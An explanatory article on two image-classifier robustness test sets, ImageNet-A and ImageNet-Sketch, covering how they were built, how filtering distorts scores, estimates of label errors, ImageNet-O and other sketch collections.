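# Natural Adversarial Examples and Sketches as Tests of Image Classifiers

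## What are natural adversarial examples and sketch tests?

Natural adversarial examples are unedited photographs that an image classifier mislabels even though a person can easily name the object in them. Sketch tests present drawings of objects to a classifier that learned those objects from photographs. Researchers use both to find out how accurate a classifier is on images unlike those it learned from. The two most widely used collections date from 2019 and take their categories from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was long the standard test of image recognition. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs covering 200 of those classes. ImageNet-Sketch holds 50,000 black-and-white, sketch-like images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.

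ImageNet-A includes images of an American alligator swimming. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that classifiers labelled these images as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, and that a small change in the scene could change the label completely. ImageNet-Sketch includes a drawing of an Afghan hound, a long-haired dog. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), AlexNet, an early and influential classifier, labelled the drawing "mop" with 74% confidence, whereas a person unsure of the breed would have guessed another dog.

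### How a classifier reaches its answer

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and computes one score for every class it knows. These raw scores, called logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$. Suppose there are only three classes, and an image gets raw scores of 5 for "alligator", 3 for "cliff" and 1 for "lynx". Softmax converts these to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The class with the highest value is the prediction, and that value is the softmax confidence.

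High confidence does not necessarily mean that a label fits the image well. Softmax divides 100% among the classes on the list, however badly they all fit. Basart (2021) notes in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that a classifier of this type has to pick one of its labels unless its designers add a catch-all "other" class. One classifier labelled an ImageNet-A photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face. Confidence can be read as the probability of being right only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, it is right on about 60% of the images to which it gives 60% confidence.

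Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. ImageNet's annual competition ranked its entrants by top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure that counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. Five guesses were allowed partly because many photographs contain several objects while the label names only one. The best ImageNet model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96%.

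Most of the classifiers that researchers have run on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch belong to one of three families.

Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and further layers combine these responses over larger and larger regions. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, reached a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% on ImageNet in tests by Recht and colleagues. In a ResNet, introduced in 2015, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes much deeper networks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, and the 152-layer version reached 78.3% in the same tests.

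Vision transformers cut an image into non-overlapping patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. Layers of self-attention then update each patch's list using information from all the other patches. Distant parts of an image can therefore interact from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network connects them gradually over successive layers.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, differs mainly in its training data, which consists of image–caption pairs from the web. It has one network for text and another for images, and the image network can be a ResNet or a vision transformer. Training pulls the representation of each image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other captions. CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class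 name into a short caption ("a photo of an alligator"), and CLIP predicts the class whose caption representation is closest to that of the image.

### Distribution shift and spurious cues

Researchers usually split one collection of images at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. A high test score shows that the model learned a rule that works on images of that kind, but it doesn't show what the rule is.

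*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its performance dropped to random guessing. It had learned position, and testing it on more images with the original layout would not have revealed this.

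Moving the shapes is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the kind of images a model is trained on and the kind it is tested on. The shift depends on the model's training images as well as the test image. A sketch is a new kind of picture for a classifier trained only on photographs, but not necessarily for one trained on images from the open web.

Position was a spurious cue in that experiment because it correlated with the class in the training images but had nothing to do with what makes something a star. The standard example from real photographs is the cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* showed in 2018 that recognition algorithms correctly handled cows on Alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that grass had become a predictor of "cow". The opposite error also occurs, and a neural network may describe a green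 hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Using the grass is statistically sound, since most photographs of cows contain it and relying on it raises accuracy in training and on any test set where the same is true. People also use context and recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less when the context is missing.

Which cues count as spurious is partly a human judgement. The background is clearly spurious in an example from Wang and colleagues: sea turtles tend to appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land, but a tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise. Fur is harder to classify. It is part of the dog and good evidence for one, but it isn't enough on its own to identify a dog, because a mop has something similar. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder",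 but add that people often have clear expectations about it.

### Three kinds of hard input

The word "adversarial" usually refers to something quite different from a photograph of an alligator. In its usual sense, an attacker takes an image that the model classifies correctly and computes a small change to its pixels that makes the model's output wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda: the network labels the original picture correctly and mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Formally, if $f(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for image $x$, then $x' = x + \epsilon$ is an adversarial example when

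$$\arg\max f(x') \neq \arg\max f(x), \qquad \|\epsilon\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

The second condition means that no colour value of any pixel moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Basart describes this limit as the standard one, adopted because larger changes could alter what a human would call the image. To find $\epsilon$, the attacker works out for every pixel which direction of change would increase the model's error, moves all the pixels slightly in that direction, trims the result back to the permitted range, and repeats:

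$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

$L$ is the model's error on the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the trimming operation. The change has to be finely tuned, and models withstand random changes much better.

A corruption is a cruder change, in which the experimenter degrades test images by a fixed procedure, such as adding random noise, rotating the image or adding artificial snow, without using any model. ImageNet-C, a test set from 2019, applies 75 such corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Because the experimenter knows how the images were changed, the cause of any loss in accuracy is also known.

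ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a real attacker can often choose any input, and so can use pictures the classifier already gets wrong instead of tampering with pixels. They collected photographs from public websites and discarded those that two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly. "Adversarial" in the dataset's name refers to this selection, and nobody took the photographs in order to fool a classifier. Because the scenes are real, the cause of each error is uncertain. An object may be half hidden, the weather may be bad, or a misleading colour may lie nearby, and several of these can occur in one picture.

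ImageNet-Sketch is not adversarial in either sense. No classifier's mistakes decided which drawings went in, and the difficulty comes from the change of medium.

These distinctions matter in practice because protection against one kind of hard input need not help with another. The main defence against computed perturbations is adversarial training, in which the model also learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes the resulting stability as narrow, because it covers small, bounded changes to natural images and does not guarantee that the model draws category boundaries where people do. Recht and colleagues had already found something similar with CIFAR-10, a smaller ten-class dataset. They tested an adversarially trained model on newly collected images, and it lost about as much accuracy as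 expected for any model with the same original score.

### Why both test sets appeared in 2019

By 2019, claims that machines had overtaken people on ImageNet were four years old. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, against a published human figure of 5.1%, and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on this task. The human figure came from one annotator, who had practised on the validation images and labelled 1,500 test images while viewing 13 example photographs per class. With a sample of that size, the human error rate is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, several times the 0.16-point gap between the two results.

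The comparison also favoured the machine because many of the human errors came from fine distinctions (ImageNet includes 120 breeds of dog) or from not knowing that a class existed. The result became better known than the caveats He and colleagues attached to it. They wrote that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people.

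Scores then levelled off, and the ImageNet competition ended in 2017. Either the task was nearly finished or the test had become too easy. To investigate, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from Flickr, the original source, using the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They then varied only how obvious the new photographs were, measured by the share of paid workers who picked each one as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, models scored about 2 points higher on the photographs workers picked most often, and about 12 points lower on photographs matched to the original set's selection rates. Every image in both versions was correctly labelled, yet accuracy differed between the versions by more than the full range among the convolutional networks developed since AlexNet.

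Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple close-ups, and that easy images had hidden many of the classifiers' shortcomings. The claim about close-ups goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Workers picked the original ImageNet photographs only 71% of the time, so by that measure they were not unusually obvious, and Recht and colleagues list object size and unusual poses only as possible reasons why some photographs are harder. But their experiment shows that a classifier's score depends heavily on which correctly labelled photographs are in the test, which was reason enough to build a test from hard ones.

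Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method meant to stop networks from relying on small local patterns. They wanted images where such patterns would be of little use, and drawings suited the purpose. The existing sketch collections they knew of covered 7, 125, and 345 classes, and none matched ImageNet in categories and size. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs can be tested on it without retraining.

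## How was ImageNet-A made, and what does a score on it mean?

Hendrycks and colleagues discarded nearly all the photographs they downloaded for ImageNet-A, so the meaning of a score depends on how they chose the ones they kept. A classifier that scores 2% on ImageNet-A may recognise more than 2% of the objects in ordinary photographs.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that were rare, vague ("spiral") or often the backdrop of a picture ("valley"), as well as classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod") and classes that overlap ("pencil case" and "pencil sharpener"). Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on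 ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 classes, so fine distinctions between similar classes are unlikely to explain a very low score on ImageNet-A.

The researchers next downloaded photographs from sites including the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where people post and identify wild animals and plants. They found pictures of each class through the labels and tags that users had attached. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. ImageNet's own test images would have been too few, because filtering would have left some classes with none.

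The researchers then filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks, both trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained one further on the 200 selected classes and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph (normally the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each). The researchers removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, even when another class scored higher. This left 8,925 dragonfly photographs.

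This method of building a test set is called adversarial filtration. Researchers had used it for language tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody had used it to collect images. They also filtered more strictly, keeping only the hardest examples, whereas the language datasets had dropped only the easiest.

Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were much more common than others. To stop them from dominating the test, the researchers kept at most 15 images of each. This left 1,452 images of dragonflies, which at 15 per confusion requires at least 97 different wrong answers.

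Finally, graduate students selected images by hand, which took several months for ImageNet-A and a companion dataset together. They looked for clear, correctly labelled images, and memorised the classes so that they could reject any image that showed objects from more than one. They chose 80 photographs of dragonflies, about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and could have chosen hundreds more with more time. The finished dataset averages about 38 photographs per class.

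Of the dragonfly photographs, 11% passed the filter, but each network's error rate on any one crop was probably much higher. A single success in 20 attempts was enough to remove a photograph, whereas an ordinary test gives a network one attempt at each image. The 11% is therefore the lowest that either network's error rate on one crop could have been. It may also include photographs with wrong user labels, because a photograph with no visible dragonfly would tend to pass the filter too.

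Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows how much the rule matters by applying a version of the filter, with one ResNet-50 instead of two, to ImageNet's own validation images of the 200 classes. Only 2.3% of the images passed. Dropping the 15% confidence condition raised this to 3.3%, and also allowing predictions from all 1,000 classes raised it to 10.1%. In an ordinary test with one central crop and images from all 1,000 classes, the same network misclassified 23.5%.

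### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

ImageNet-A collects one network's errors, but it is of wider interest because Hendrycks and colleagues found that other networks share them. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network whose layers are connected differently, scored 2.16% on ImageNet-A, roughly 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs. VGG-16, an older design, scored 2.63%. Guessing at random among 200 classes would give 0.5%. Some larger and newer networks did considerably better, but none of those in the original paper came near their usual accuracy.

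The errors might not have carried over to other networks. Pixel changes computed to fool one network often work only on networks of the same family. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filtered language examples that fooled BERT did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1. The strict image filter probably helped, since a photograph is unlikely to fool two networks on every crop by chance.

The best evidence on this point comes from a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch. It had the same design as the filter networks but was trained separately, and it scored only 2.17%. If the photographs were hard mostly because of accidents in the original training runs, the new network should have classified many of them correctly.

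Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how far ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet as a collection, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A fixed network called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers describing its content. For each collection, one then computes the average of these lists, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

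$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the patterns of variation differ more. Two collections with the same averages and patterns of variation have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them.

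That is a large shift, but the number doesn't show that the filter caused it. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes, while ImageNet's validation set covers 1,000, and it draws on sources such as iNaturalist. Even an unfiltered sample of the downloaded images would have differed somewhat from ImageNet.

### How well do people do?

The claim that people find these photographs easy rests mainly on one figure. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students were approximately 90% accurate on ImageNet-A, but they do not describe the task or say how many students or images were involved. Graduate students also built the dataset, memorising its classes and selecting clear images. If the same students were the ones tested, they were not typical viewers.

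A check by Guo gives some reason to doubt the 90% figure. He showed a volunteer 200 ImageNet-A photographs with their labels and dictionary definitions, and asked whether each label was correct. The volunteer answered "unclear" for 60 of them, but reached a decision on 29 of 30 ordinary ImageNet images included as a control. The controls were fairly easy, since Guo used only images on which two earlier relabellings agreed. The result also doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, because judging a label against a strict definition differs from picking the best of 200 classes. Even so, a fair number of ImageNet-A photographs seem hard to identify at a glance.

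### What selection does to the score

The two filter networks score essentially 0% on ImageNet-A because the researchers removed every photograph those networks classified correctly. Networks of similar or lower ability also score close to zero, and the order of their scores means very little. AlexNet scored 1.77% and the newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, a gap of 30 photographs out of 7,500, although the two are about 20 points apart on ImageNet itself. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, is also clearly better than AlexNet on ImageNet, but it scored only 1.15% on ImageNet-A.

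Guo ran 103 classifiers, including AlexNet, on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs. ResNet-50 came last, but this doesn't show that it is the worst of them, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. In the same study, a large CLIP model came last on a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a 2023 test set of images that this model had failed to classify under any of 324 crops.

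Language researchers have found the same problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering disproportionately hurts models that share a pretrained base with the filter model. These models dropped several places in the rankings, except for the weakest ones, which were already at the bottom.

Filtering also distorts the scores of models more accurate than the filter model, but in a different way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models on a range of test sets. On test sets that nobody had filtered with a model, accuracy rose fairly steadily with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the trend had a "knee" at ResNet-50, the filter model. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet stayed close to chance, while more accurate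 ones improved very quickly. Among the most accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A.

Taori and colleagues chose the exact position of the break, because they fitted separate lines to the models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. Still, the filter would be expected to produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one. A model about as accurate as ResNet-50 shares most of the mistakes that define the test. A somewhat better model avoids some of them, and its score jumps because the test contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

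Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily create a harder distribution shift, and they point to a precedent in language processing. Swag, a filtered test of commonsense reasoning, appeared when the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. A filtered test may be hard only for the kind of model that existed when it was made. This is partly true of ImageNet-A. The errors carried over to many networks of its time, but the very low scores overstated how far image classifiers had to go.

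The dragonflies can show how a filtered score relates to accuracy on the whole pool. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model classifies 90% of the 72,488 discarded photographs correctly and 10% of the 8,925 that passed the filter. Its accuracy on all the downloads is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 72{,}488 + 0.10 \times 8{,}925}{81{,}413} \approx 81\%$$

This model would score 10% on a test made only from the retained photographs. A second imaginary model gets 95% of the discarded photographs right and 5% of the retained ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool is about 85%, so it is the better classifier of dragonflies, but it scores half as much as the first model on the filtered test. Estimating how often a classifier will fail on photographs from iNaturalist would require a random sample of the downloads, including the easy ones.

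Hendrycks and colleagues left out the easy images because a classifier can get many photographs right through spurious cues, and filtering removes images that such cues are enough to solve. However, it also removes every image in which the network correctly recognised the object itself, because the filter does not distinguish between the two cases. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) raises this objection to filtered language tests, which can lose all coverage of skills that the task requires but that the filter model has already mastered. For example, ImageNet-A would not show that a new classifier had become worse at recognising clear, well-lit dragonflies.

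The filter also changes what kind of photograph remains. Guo ran his version on ImageNet's validation images and measured the labelled object in those that passed and had correct labels. The object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% across all images of the 200 classes. If the filter had the same effect on the downloaded photographs, ImageNet-A is to a considerable extent a test of finding small objects. The score alone can't show whether a model fails because the object is small, because it is off-centre or because of what surrounds it.

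### How many of the labels are wrong?

A filter that keeps the images that a classifier gets wrong also tends to collect mislabeled images along with hard ones. If a photograph of a damselfly has the label "dragonfly", a classifier that correctly answers "damselfly" counts as wrong, and the photograph passes the filter.

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using new annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Their annotators drew a box around every object that stood out in each image and named it. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%. His version of the ImageNet-A filter had a smaller but still large effect, raising the share of wrong labels among images of the 200 classes from 6.5% to 24.1%.

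So without the students' manual selection, perhaps a quarter of ImageNet-A's labels would have been wrong, or more if the users' tags were less reliable than ImageNet's labels. Two studies have used very different methods to estimate how many errors remain.

Volkov and colleagues used the agreement of two models, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and SigLIP2-g, an image–text model similar in kind to CLIP. On ImageNet's validation images of the 200 classes, when both models gave the same answer, it was wrong only 2.57% of the time according to the new annotations. On ImageNet-A the models agreed on 3,541 photographs, and their shared answer differed from the dataset's label in 14.80% of these cases. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong labels:

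$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

The estimated 433 errors are 5.8% of the 7,500 photographs. They call this a lower bound because the calculation counts no errors among the photographs on which the two models disagreed. But it also assumes that when the models agree, they are wrong no more often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is a strong assumption for photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. If the models share some mistakes on ImageNet-A, some of the 433 are the models' errors rather than the dataset's, and the true number could be lower.

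Guo relied on the judgement of one volunteer, who reached a decision on 140 labels and judged 10% of them wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). This figure seems somewhat too low, because on the control images the volunteer accepted 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong and rejected none of the correct ones. Correcting for this gives 14%, with an interval from 7% to 25%. The volunteer answered "unclear" for another 60 labels. The share of errors among all 200 would be 7% if those labels were all correct and 37% if they were all wrong.

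Guo also tried to automate the audit with two recent vision–language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both flagged the label in only 4.0% of 600 photographs. In the part of the sample that the volunteer had checked, they jointly caught only one of the 14 labels the volunteer called wrong. Either the models missed most of the errors or the volunteer was too strict. One annotator's judgments aren't enough to tell which, though the control images give no sign that the volunteer was too strict.

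The best current estimate is therefore that about one label in ten is wrong, with a wide margin of error. This is not measurably worse than ImageNet itself, which suggests that the months of manual selection removed most of the errors the filter had let in. Label errors hardly mattered for the classifiers of 2019, which scored around 2%, but they matter much more at high scores. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that named every object correctly would score about 90%, and the best of Guo's 103 models already scored 91.5% on his sample. At that level, a model could gain by matching wrong labels as well as by recognising more objects.

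### ImageNet-O and unknown objects

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues released a second filtered dataset, ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier has no correct label for such an image, so the test measures whether its confidence is suitably low. The researchers started from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 standard ones. From the remainder they kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those 1,000 classes, and then picked clear ones by hand. The dataset includes images of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resemble ImageNet's images of triceratops.

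To score a classifier, researchers mix these images with ImageNet's validation images of 200 known classes and rank them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. A good detector puts the unknown objects at the start of the list. At any cut-off, precision is the share of images before it that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown images that come before it. The score is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every cut-off. A random order gives 16.67%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images are unknown, and a perfect order gives 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and AlexNet 15.4%, slightly worse than chance.

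The test depends on the unknown images containing nothing from the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from ImageNet-O for *In or Out?* (2023) and found that 20.2% of those they could judge contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. Some supposedly unknown classes overlap with known ones by definition. For instance, ImageNet-22K has a class for analytical balances, and the standard 1,000 include "scale". Other images have a known object somewhere in the scene. The filter probably made the problem worse, because classifiers are more likely to be confident when an image contains a known object.

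Better classifiers lose points on these images. In one example from the several test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, a photo shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and its justified confidence counted as a mistake. ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as detecting an unknown object. It is less certain how much this distorts the original ImageNet-O scores, because Bitterwolf and colleagues counted objects from all 1,000 classes, while the original test uses classifiers for only 200 of them.

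## How was ImageNet-Sketch made, and what does a score on it mean?

Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch by collecting pictures from Google image searches and cleaning the results by hand, so it avoids the distortions that a filter model introduces. A score on it depends on what Google returned for 1,000 searches, and those pictures are more mixed than the dataset's name suggests.

### From a Google search to 50,889 images

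Wang and colleagues sought 100 images for each ImageNet class by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with the colour setting on "black and white". They then deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. They aimed for 50 images per class, or 50,000 in all, which matches the size of ImageNet's validation set.

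The released dataset has slightly more than 50,000 images. TensorFlow, a software library that distributes a copy, lists 50,889, so some classes must have more than 50 images. The extra images seem to have been there from the start, because in the original paper AlexNet classified 6,123 drawings correctly and scored 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,900.

The manual cleaning was important because a search engine matches words as well as pictures. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and a search for "sketch of crane" can return either.

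*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) lists ImageNet-Sketch among algorithmically synthesized test sets, next to ImageNet-C. This is a mistake, because the search returned existing pictures and the only processing was flipping and rotating. Each ImageNet-C image is a degraded version of a known photograph, so a researcher can compare a classifier's answers before and after the change. The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have no matching photographs, so a researcher can compare only average accuracy.

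### What changes when a photograph becomes a drawing

ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet, and a drawing usually keeps an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. It loses the colour and simplifies or removes the texture. Many drawings show a single object on blank paper, without surroundings that could help or mislead a classifier. The person drawing also chooses which details to include, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it.

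These changes affect some classes much more than others. The sample images that Wang and colleagues published include a goldfish, which loses its distinctive colour, and a giant panda, which is already black and white. They also include a bookshop, where the classifier has to recognise the surroundings themselves.

The loss of colour is probably a small part of the difficulty. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 that scored about 92% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 still scored 87.7% when the researchers converted the test images to greyscale. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, and colour may matter more for telling apart ImageNet's 1,000. An ImageNet-Sketch score can't show how much of the difficulty comes from colour, because texture, background and detail change along with it.

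AlexNet scored 12% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 56.5% on ImageNet photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so although AlexNet lost most of its accuracy, some of what it had learned from photographs carried over to drawings. This score is easier to interpret than AlexNet's 1.77% on ImageNet-A, which is low largely because of how that dataset's images were filtered.

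### How sketch-like are the sketches?

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) calls ImageNet-Sketch "void of color and texture", while *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) says that it includes paintings and illustrations as well as sketches. Google's "black and white" setting allows shades of grey, so a search can return a bare outline, a shaded pencil portrait or something close to a black-and-white photograph.

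Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They called an image "natural" if it kept fine texture, as photographs and high-quality computer renderings do, and a "rendition" if its textures were flat or simplified. They counted 937 renditions, 49 natural images and 14 ambiguous ones. If the sample is representative, the full dataset contains about 2,500 images with photographic texture.

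That is a small share, but it can make up a noticeable part of a low score. Suppose AlexNet did as well on the natural images as it does on ImageNet photographs. They would then contribute

$$0.049 \times 56.5 \approx 2.8$$

of its 12 percentage points, and its accuracy on the remaining images would be just under 10%. This is probably an overestimate of the effect, because these images still lack colour.

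Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, by using an automatic classifier to keep only clear renditions. This left 34,564 images from ImageNet-Sketch and removed nine classes entirely. A CLIP model that they had trained only on photographs averaged 22.0% on the original seven sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones. A CLIP model trained on a mixture of photographs and renditions scored about 40% before and after cleaning. Photographic images in a sketch test therefore seem to raise scores mainly for models trained only on photographs, which are the models the test was meant for. Some of the other six sets contain more such images than ImageNet-Sketch does, so the effect on ImageNet-Sketch alone may be smaller.

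### Copies, wrong labels and look-alike classes

Wang and colleagues' description of the dataset does not give the number of flipped or rotated copies or list the classes that needed them, and no published count appears to exist. A class with copies counts as much in the overall score as any other, even though it has fewer distinct drawings. Suppose a class has 25 drawings, each with one mirrored copy. A classifier will usually give both versions the same answer, so the class provides about 25 independent tests rather than 50. For a classifier that is right half the time, this raises the standard error of its accuracy on that class from about 7 percentage points to 10. Rotated copies also make errors harder to interpret. Photographs rarely show a dog or a teapot on its side, so a classifier may fail because of the rotation rather than the drawing.

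Wrong labels are better documented, though nobody has relabelled the whole dataset by hand. Volkov and colleagues applied the two-model method they had used on ImageNet-A. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed on 33,120 of the sketches, and their answer differed from the label for 13.38% of these, compared with an error rate of 4.74% on ImageNet photographs. The same calculation as before gives about 2,860 wrong labels, or 5.6% of the dataset. This estimate again assumes that the models are as reliable on the sketches as on ImageNet photographs, but Volkov and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that. Among ImageNet validation images with one correct label, GPT-5.4 was about 2 percentage points less accurate on artistic renditions than overall, and SigLIP2-g about 4 points less.

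The volunteer in Guo's study judged 34% of 96 sketches to have wrong labels (95% confidence interval 24% to 44%). This figure doesn't apply to the whole of ImageNet-Sketch, because the sketches came from ImageNet-Hard, which kept only images that a large CLIP model had failed to classify. In Guo's random sample of 600 ImageNet-Hard images, 180 came from ImageNet-Sketch, which implies that about 3,300 of the benchmark's 10,980 images did. If a third of those have wrong labels, they make up about 2% of ImageNet-Sketch. That is a rough minimum, because some of the easier drawings may also have wrong labels. An overall rate of 5% or 6% is plausible, but it could be several points higher.

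A drawing can also lack the detail needed to recover its correct label. One picture labelled "red wine" has no colour, so nothing shows that the wine is red, and AlexNet predicted "goblet" with 74% confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of a goblet is in the picture. They also found drawings of keyboards with missing keys, which look much like crossword puzzles. The problem is probably worse for the 120 dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in coat colour.

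ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes separate, including classes with similar shapes that are hard to tell apart in a sketch. *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches* (2022) avoids part of this problem in its own dataset, Im4Sketch, by merging such classes before testing. Look-alike classes probably don't explain most of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-Sketch, because its top-5 accuracy was only 24.8%, meaning that the correct class was not among its five best guesses for about three out of four drawings.

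### Other collections of drawings and renditions

The three collections that Wang and colleagues cite as models differ from ImageNet-Sketch in size, and each also differs in how people made the drawings or how researchers use them.

PACS has seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train a network on three of the styles and test it on the fourth, so a network tested on sketches has already been trained on paintings and cartoons. In results that Wang and colleagues cite, AlexNet scored 54% on the sketches, about 63% on each of the other two artistic styles and 88% on the photographs. The 54% is little help in judging how hard these sketches are compared with those in ImageNet-Sketch, because guessing among seven classes would score 14%.

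For the Sketchy dataset, people drew the objects in particular photographs. According to *Stacked Adversarial Network for Zero-Shot Sketch based Image Retrieval* (2020), it has 75,471 sketches of 12,500 photographs in 125 classes, about six sketches per photograph. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's answer on a sketch with its answer on the original photograph, which ImageNet-Sketch does not allow.

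Quick Draw contains doodles in 345 classes. People received a class name and had 20 seconds to draw it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warns that a doodle may be incomplete or may not match its label.

DomainNet has about 596,000 images in 345 classes. It combines 172,500 doodles from Quick Draw with photographs, clip art, paintings, infographics and 70,386 sketches. It has more sketches than ImageNet-Sketch, but some of its classes, such as the Great Wall of China and paper clips, are not ImageNet classes. Researchers therefore have to drop part of DomainNet before testing an ImageNet classifier on it.

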